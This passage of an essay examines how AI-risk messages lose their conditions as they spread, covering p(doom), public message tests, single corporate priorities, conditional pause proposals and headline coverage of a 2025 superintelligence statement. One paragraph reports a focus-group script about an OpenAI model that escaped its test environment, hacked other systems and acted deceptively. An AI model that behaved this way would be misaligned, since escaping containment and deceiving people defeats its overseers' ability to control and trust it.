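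Arnold had assumed that Yudkowsky more or less invented p(doom), and was surprised to find him campaigning against it. *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* (2025) reproduces Yudkowsky's argument that the probability should depend on what people do about the risk, and that people with the same number may have wildly different ideas of how AI works. He also argued that most people lack the training to express such a number meaningfully, and that forcing a rough intuition into one may distort it. He thought p(doom) had become a marker of identity, like an astrological sign. He suggested asking instead for the minimum policy that would be necessary and sufficient to prevent extinction.

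Commenters had trouble with that question too, asking whose policy it meant, why there should be a single one, and how much remaining risk would count as prevention. One commenter thought it would be crazy to discuss AI takeover without giving a bottom-line estimate. Arnold compromised by giving ranges and by separating the risk of building superintelligence soon with present techniques from the risk all things considered. This distinction restores two of the conditions that the book title leaves out.

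In 2026, a podcast host defended asking guests for their p(doom) as a starting point. He estimated that the answer gives about one bit of information, because it separates guests who say between 10% and 90% from those who are confident either way. That is a fair reason to ask the question at the start of a long interview, where guests can go on to explain their answer, but not to pass the number around alone. *In partial defence of p(doom)* likewise argues that the reasons behind the number are the interesting part, and that the term is not particularly worth spreading.

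### What message tests have found

Researchers have also started to test AI messages on the public. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,063 people in the US about 18 messages, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four randomly selected messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Messages about existential risk came last overall and ranked worst or second worst in most demographic groups.

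The method forces people to choose, so it can rank messages but can't show whether any of them changes minds. Scores also depended heavily on wording. The mental health theme scored badly largely because of one message, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." The other two averaged about zero. With only three messages per theme, the low score for existential risk might partly reflect the researchers' choice of wording. They suggested that a message as stark as the book title may fail because people defend themselves against reminders of death, but said they had no direct experimental evidence that this happens with AI.

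People may also find a message compelling without changing their views. ScienceBlog's *Yawning to Unemployment, Warnings About AI Taking Jobs Fall on Deaf Ears* describes an experiment in which researchers gave Americans various dates when transformative AI might arrive, some as early as 2026. Most participants didn't change their minds about when automation would affect them or what the government should do. Jobs ranked first among the themes in the ranking test, so ranking alone is a poor basis for choosing a slogan.

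Messages about extinction don't seem to make people less worried about AI's present harms, such as bias. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* reports three online experiments, with 10,800 participants in total, in which stories about catastrophe did not have this effect. This weakens one common argument against talking about extinction, though it doesn't show that such talk leads to action.

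Describing a recent event may help more than finding a better phrase. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports how focus groups of conservatives and liberals reacted to scripts about AI that the research firm Engagious tested in July and August 2026. The July script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, which liberals found fairly convincing but conservatives did not. The August script replaced the warnings with the story of an OpenAI model that had escaped its closed test environment, hacked others and acted deceptively. Catastrophic risks then seemed much more plausible to participants, most of whom hadn't heard of the incident.

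Engagious didn't randomly assign people to the scripts, and it changed other parts of the August version too, so the incident may not account for all of that version's success. The successful script was also far longer than a slogan. It started with current problems such as jobs and harm to children, moved on to the incident and then to future catastrophes, and ended with specific policies. Conservatives were more receptive to those policies than to "more regulation", which suggests that broad demands aren't always easier to accept than specific ones.

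An extinction warning did spread widely the next month, when the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research there, publicly backed Coxon's claim and put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10% (Fortune, 2026). The low ranking from October 2025 may therefore not hold after an alarming incident, or when people inside AI companies give the warning.

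Choosing messages by their effect has its own critics. In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* (2026), the AI researcher Andrew Ng wrote that he respects people who sincerely fear extinction, though he deeply disagrees with them, but he objected to organisations that survey the public to find whatever will turn it against AI. Trippenbach and colleagues openly aim to mobilise people over jobs and children, then direct that support towards safety testing, audits and liability rules that would also reduce catastrophic risks. They concede that such a campaign could achieve only shallow measures, such as age restrictions on chatbots. The five-word limit makes this risk more serious, because a public that remembers only "AI is taking our jobs" might be satisfied with a retraining programme.

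None of these studies tested the limit directly. Trippenbach and colleagues deliberately kept their messages similar in length, and the others didn't compare short and long versions of the same claim or measure what people remembered later. Researchers could run a fairly simple test by showing randomly chosen groups the book title, the title with "probably" added, or the authors' full sentence, then asking everyone a week later to write down the claim and explain what "it" was.

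## What happens to conditions in company priorities and AI policy demands

Messages lose their qualifications as people retell them, but an "and" or an "if" can also fail even when everyone remembers it. Dan Luu, a programmer and blogger, saw this happen while working on Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing business, and described it in a Twitter thread that Arnold reposted on LessWrong in March 2023.

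When Luu joined Azure, he asked people what the biggest risk to it was. Most said that with more global outages, major customers would lose trust and leave for good, which could cripple the business. Yet the vice-presidents talked only about speed. When Luu asked why, he was told that if they also mentioned reliability, teams would use it as an excuse for shipping late and use the need for speed as an excuse for outages, and the company would get neither.

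A message with two goals can fail even when people remember both. An engineer could recite both halves and still pick whichever one justified the work already done, because joining two goals with "and" leaves unclear which to sacrifice when they conflict. Luu defended the much-mocked motto "move fast and break things" because it at least makes clear which side to choose.

Microsoft's leaders later switched the message from speed to reliability. When Luu later checked, third-party measurements rated Azure as more reliable than Google's cloud and close enough to Amazon's that outages no longer threatened the business. Luu had seen quite a few senior managers at large companies try a mixed message and had never seen it work, though he had seen it work at a startup. His blog had the same problem, but he didn't mind because a post is still useful if only 5% of readers understand it. At a company,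 if only 5% of staff understand a plan and the rest act on different parts of it, they get in each other's way.

This is one insider's testimony. Azure's recovery is weak evidence for the single message, because Microsoft presumably did much more than change what its executives said. Nobody knows what would have happened if the executives had asked for both from the start, and they took a serious gamble by leaving the greatest risk out of the message for so long. Luu gives no names or numbers to support the claim about other companies, so readers can't check it. The mechanism is still plausible, and it doesn't depend on how much people can hold in mind.

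One LessWrong commenter thought that large organisations put the detail into written rules and use a single value only to steer daily decisions. For example, if a rule blocks any release that fails its tests, engineers don't have to weigh speed against reliability. Another commenter accepted that two roughly equal priorities would clash but saw no reason a second couldn't survive if leaders clearly ranked it much lower. Ranking them settles the conflict, but if safety is the lower priority, it will lose whenever the two clash, unless a rule lets it override the first.

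### Readiness to stop inside an AI company

Arnold published *"Carefully Bootstrapped Alignment" is organizationally hard* (2023) a day before reposting Luu's thread. It concerns plans in which a company uses weaker AI systems to help make stronger ones safe, and pauses if the next system would be too dangerous. Employees practise the first part of such a plan every day, but the condition for pausing may not arise for years.

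Arnold thought people at AI companies put the organisational side of this somewhere in their top seven priorities. He believed it had to be in the top three, or the company would eventually cause a catastrophe. Everyone with power in the company, including engineers who could take their ideas elsewhere, would have to treat being ready to stop as one of their main jobs.

He wanted staff to understand the plan because people who don't know what they would do during a pause may worry about losing their jobs, which makes it harder for managers to prepare for one. He also thought staff who didn't believe in the danger were likely to get around the safety procedures, or to quit and continue the same research at a less careful company. A written rule requiring a pause can't make people notice the subtle signs that one is due, or stop them from leaving.

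Arnold admitted that "top three" was a strong claim and that he wasn't sure he could argue for it persuasively. He based it on a decade of trying to change how groups behave. He had found that people who make ten things a top priority have no top priorities, that changing a culture takes active attention over a long time, and that a project needs an owner with the chief executive's backing. He asked for the top three rather than first place because a successful company also needs excellent researchers and good operations.

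Three priorities are still too many by Luu's account, since he thought a large company could communicate only one. Leaders might manage three among themselves while giving staff one at a time, but Arnold wanted the staff to understand the plan too. Arnold's advice to founders fits Luu's account better. He told them to keep the company small until they had a good culture and a plan for preserving it as they grew, and Luu had seen a mixed message work only at a startup. Large companies have a harder job. Arnold gave the example of an Iowa hospital group that reported far fewer serious accidents after eight years of effort, though he couldn't tell exactly what its accident rate measured.

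One commenter on Luu's thread thought that effective altruists and rationalists should have told people never to work for companies that advance AI capabilities, because more nuanced advice had arguably helped Anthropic and OpenAI. That rule would have been easier to pass on, but it would also have kept away many of the people most willing to stop, and Arnold's version of the plan depends on having them inside the companies.

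### "Shut it all down" and its rivals

Another commenter observed that activists often behave like the Azure executives, handling trade-offs sensibly in their own lives but asking society for one clear-cut goal. *Schelling points in the AGI policy space* (2024) gives a reason for doing this in AI policy. A Schelling point is an option that people settle on without agreeing beforehand, because each expects the others to pick it. The post cites Arnold's limit and argues that a policy needs to be a Schelling point if many people are to support the same version of it.

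The clearest example was "Shut it all down", the author's name for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's aim of having governments pause all AI research involving smarter-than-human systems. People who pass on a policy change it, sometimes by mistake and sometimes because another version suits them better. Someone who hears a garbled version of "Shut it all down" can work out what everyone else is supporting, helped by familiar precedents such as nuclear disarmament and the bans on ozone-damaging CFCs.

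If the demand is to shut everything down "if we see evidence of unprompted deception and power-seeking", somebody has to decide what counts as evidence and what counts as unprompted. A company that wants to continue can push for definitions that its own models don't meet. A limit on the computing power used to train a model has a similar weakness, because no number is more obvious than another and a company can ask for a higher one. The author allowed that a particular number could become a Schelling point if people settled on it.

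This is a good argument that conditions are easier to bend, but a weaker one that the plain version stays intact. People correct a garbled message towards what seems obvious to them, which may not be the intended meaning. "It all" already omits the limit to smarter-than-human systems, so a listener might reconstruct the message as a ban on every kind of AI, the same misreading that worried Miles about "Pause AI".

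The post describes three other policies that people could rally around:

- Effective accelerationism, a movement for faster AI development, has slogans such as "It's time to build" but no coherent programme. The author thought it worked anyway, because investors and programmers hope to get rich and other supporters fear centralised control of AI.
- "We must beat China" becomes truer as it spreads. The more the United States acts as if it were in a race, the more reason China has to join one.
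- "Only One Org" would let a single organisation do AGI research and ban it everywhere else. The author expected this to beat "Shut it all down" from an equal start, because people would have to give up less and each country that joined would put pressure on the rest.

"Only One Org" still requires a threshold. The author expected governments to enforce it partly by outlawing training runs above a certain amount of computing power, so officials would have to choose a number that campaigners never mention.

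A commenter thought the post had the order wrong. They argued that slogans usually spread first, because they are easy to communicate and suit what a group already believes, and people then start coordinating around them without much reflection. Effective accelerationism seems to fit this pattern. If the commenter is right, campaigners have less control than the post implies. They can invent "Only One Org" and show that it would make an excellent rallying point, but people won't rally around it unless it catches on for other reasons.

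### Conditions for people who will read them

The main argument for keeping a condition is that it may make the policy better. A contributor to an EA Forum debate in September 2023 preferred a conditional pause, which would require developers to stop once a system reached a set score on tests of dangerous abilities. One possible trigger was a model that could complete, with 80% reliability, 80% of the subtasks needed to copy itself and survive on its own. The developer could continue after providing enough evidence that the risks wouldn't arise.

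The contributor argued that safety researchers would then have more powerful models to study before the pause began. A conditional pause would also attract wider support, since most people agree that nobody should build a very dangerous system, and companies wouldn't have to stop anything they were already doing. One reply warned that political agreements take years to reach, so governments shouldn't wait to start. But this is mostly a reason to agree on the trigger early, which the contributor also wanted.

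The contributor conceded that an unconditional pause is easier to explain. When a message to the public is limited to about five words, even a small difference in simplicity could be a big advantage. The contributor proposed talking to policymakers, researchers and AI companies, who could take in the condition, and not building public pressure for a pause at all, partly because the public would end up demanding an unconditional one. This keeps the message intact but gives up the large audience and the pressure it can apply. The contributor called that pressure a huge advantage.

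People divided in a similar way in a discussion the following month. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano supported policies in which a company commits to particular protections as its models become more dangerous, and to pausing if those protections aren't ready. The name "responsible scaling policy" leaves out the pause. One commenter feared that the public would take it to mean pushing ahead was perfectly safe. Christiano agreed that "responsible" might be the wrong word if it gave a false sense of security, and someone else objected to "scaling" because it implies that scaling will continue.

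Christiano had also written that a global, well-enforced pause would reduce the risk further, though he thought it would be hard to achieve and costly. In the comments on his post, the person who disliked the name wanted people to publicize this widely. Another commenter replied that causes suffer when scientists have to endorse the most extreme policy. The first commenter answered that anyone can say both that a pause would solve the problem and that some other policy is more likely to work in practice. The reply, which appears to be the one that linked to Arnold's post, was that this is "a lot of nuance" for the general public. The first commenter then settled for including both points in every detailed policy document, so that influential people would know them, but not on bumper stickers.

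This arrangement only works if someone has worked out the details. *The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome (a lawyer's take)* (2025) criticises proposals to ban any AI that could lead to human extinction, because the law has to act before the harm and nobody can confirm that a system meets that definition until it's too late. The author, a corporate lawyer, expected company lawyers to exploit any vagueness, much as multinationals avoid most of the tax that a law was meant to collect. The lawyer wanted limits as precise as those in nuclear agreements, which rely on measurable quantities such as 8 kilograms of plutonium. For AI, the limits could perhaps be based on whether a system can replicate itself or acquire resources on a large scale.

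A lawyer used the five-word limit in a comment to distinguish the phrase people campaign for from the text of the law. The US assault weapons ban listed specific models and features, and magazines holding more than ten rounds, but its supporters could call for an "assault weapons ban." The lawyer didn't mind campaigns being less precise than laws, but thought campaigners must have a better answer than "anything that leads to extinction" when a legislator asks what to prohibit, because otherwise policymakers would choose whatever was easiest to measure, probably computing power.

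A slogan can also lead to a law that is precise but misses its purpose. Another commenter argued that much of the assault weapons ban concerned how a gun looked, while more powerful hunting rifles remained legal. People who know only the slogan will have no way to notice the problem.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

One example is a 30-word statement from October 2025, six years after Arnold's post. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns about the dangers of AI, called it "short-and-sweet". The first ten words call for a prohibition on the development of superintelligence. The other twenty set two conditions for lifting the prohibition: "broad scientific consensus" that development "will be done safely and controllably", and "strong public buy-in".

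Neither condition appeared in any of eight news headlines. Four mentioned only a call for a ban: Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025), Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025), Engadget's *Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and 800 others want a ban on AI* and a Reuters story that ran as The Sunday Guardian's *US right-wing media figures, tech pioneers call for superintelligent AI ban* (2025). The Agence France-Presse version, SpaceDaily's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025), made the prohibition sound permanent. Two headlines suggested that it could be temporary. Axios' *AI leaders push to pause superintelligence* (2025) used "pause", and CBS News' *Many big names in group of unlikely allies seeking ban, for now* added the two words "for now".

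The eighth headline shows that lack of space wasn't the only cause. O'Brien's *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak* (2025), an Associated Press story in Fortune, had a 23-word headline, and eight of those words were celebrities' names. The last five, "before it destroys the world", gave a reason for the ban instead of the Statement's conditions for ending it. Even the institute's own press release, Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026), mentioned the signatories and a poll in its headline and put the conditions in the first paragraph.

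Readers who went beyond the headline often saw the safety condition, but less often the one about public support. The opening summaries from Axios and Bloomberg Government and the subheading at Engadget mentioned only safety. The Reuters story in The Sunday Guardian had both conditions in its first sentence, but changed public buy-in to the public demanding superintelligence, which is a much stronger requirement. Several of the stories also quoted the whole Statement further down.

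The signatories didn't agree on a short version of the proposal. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said in Hardin's press release that experts wanted to "ban" superintelligence. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed, wrote in the same release that the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and only required adequate safety measures. Someone who had seen only a headline would probably think it was a ban, as Tegmark's wording suggests.

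How much was lost depends on what the Statement was for. According to its preamble, which Mowshowitz reproduced in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, the aim was to make it widely known that a growing number of experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence. Every headline except Semafor's, which mentioned only a petition, conveyed at least that some prominent people were opposed. The conditions would matter far more to a government that had adopted the prohibition and needed to decide when to lift it.

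The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced in September 2026, covers more than its name suggests. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, also includes a pause on advanced AI development until a new federal agency has set safety rules, and it defines superintelligence to include systems that only match human abilities across a broad range of tasks. Sanders's office put both the ban and the pause in its press release headline, but Axios' headline, *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), kept only the ban.
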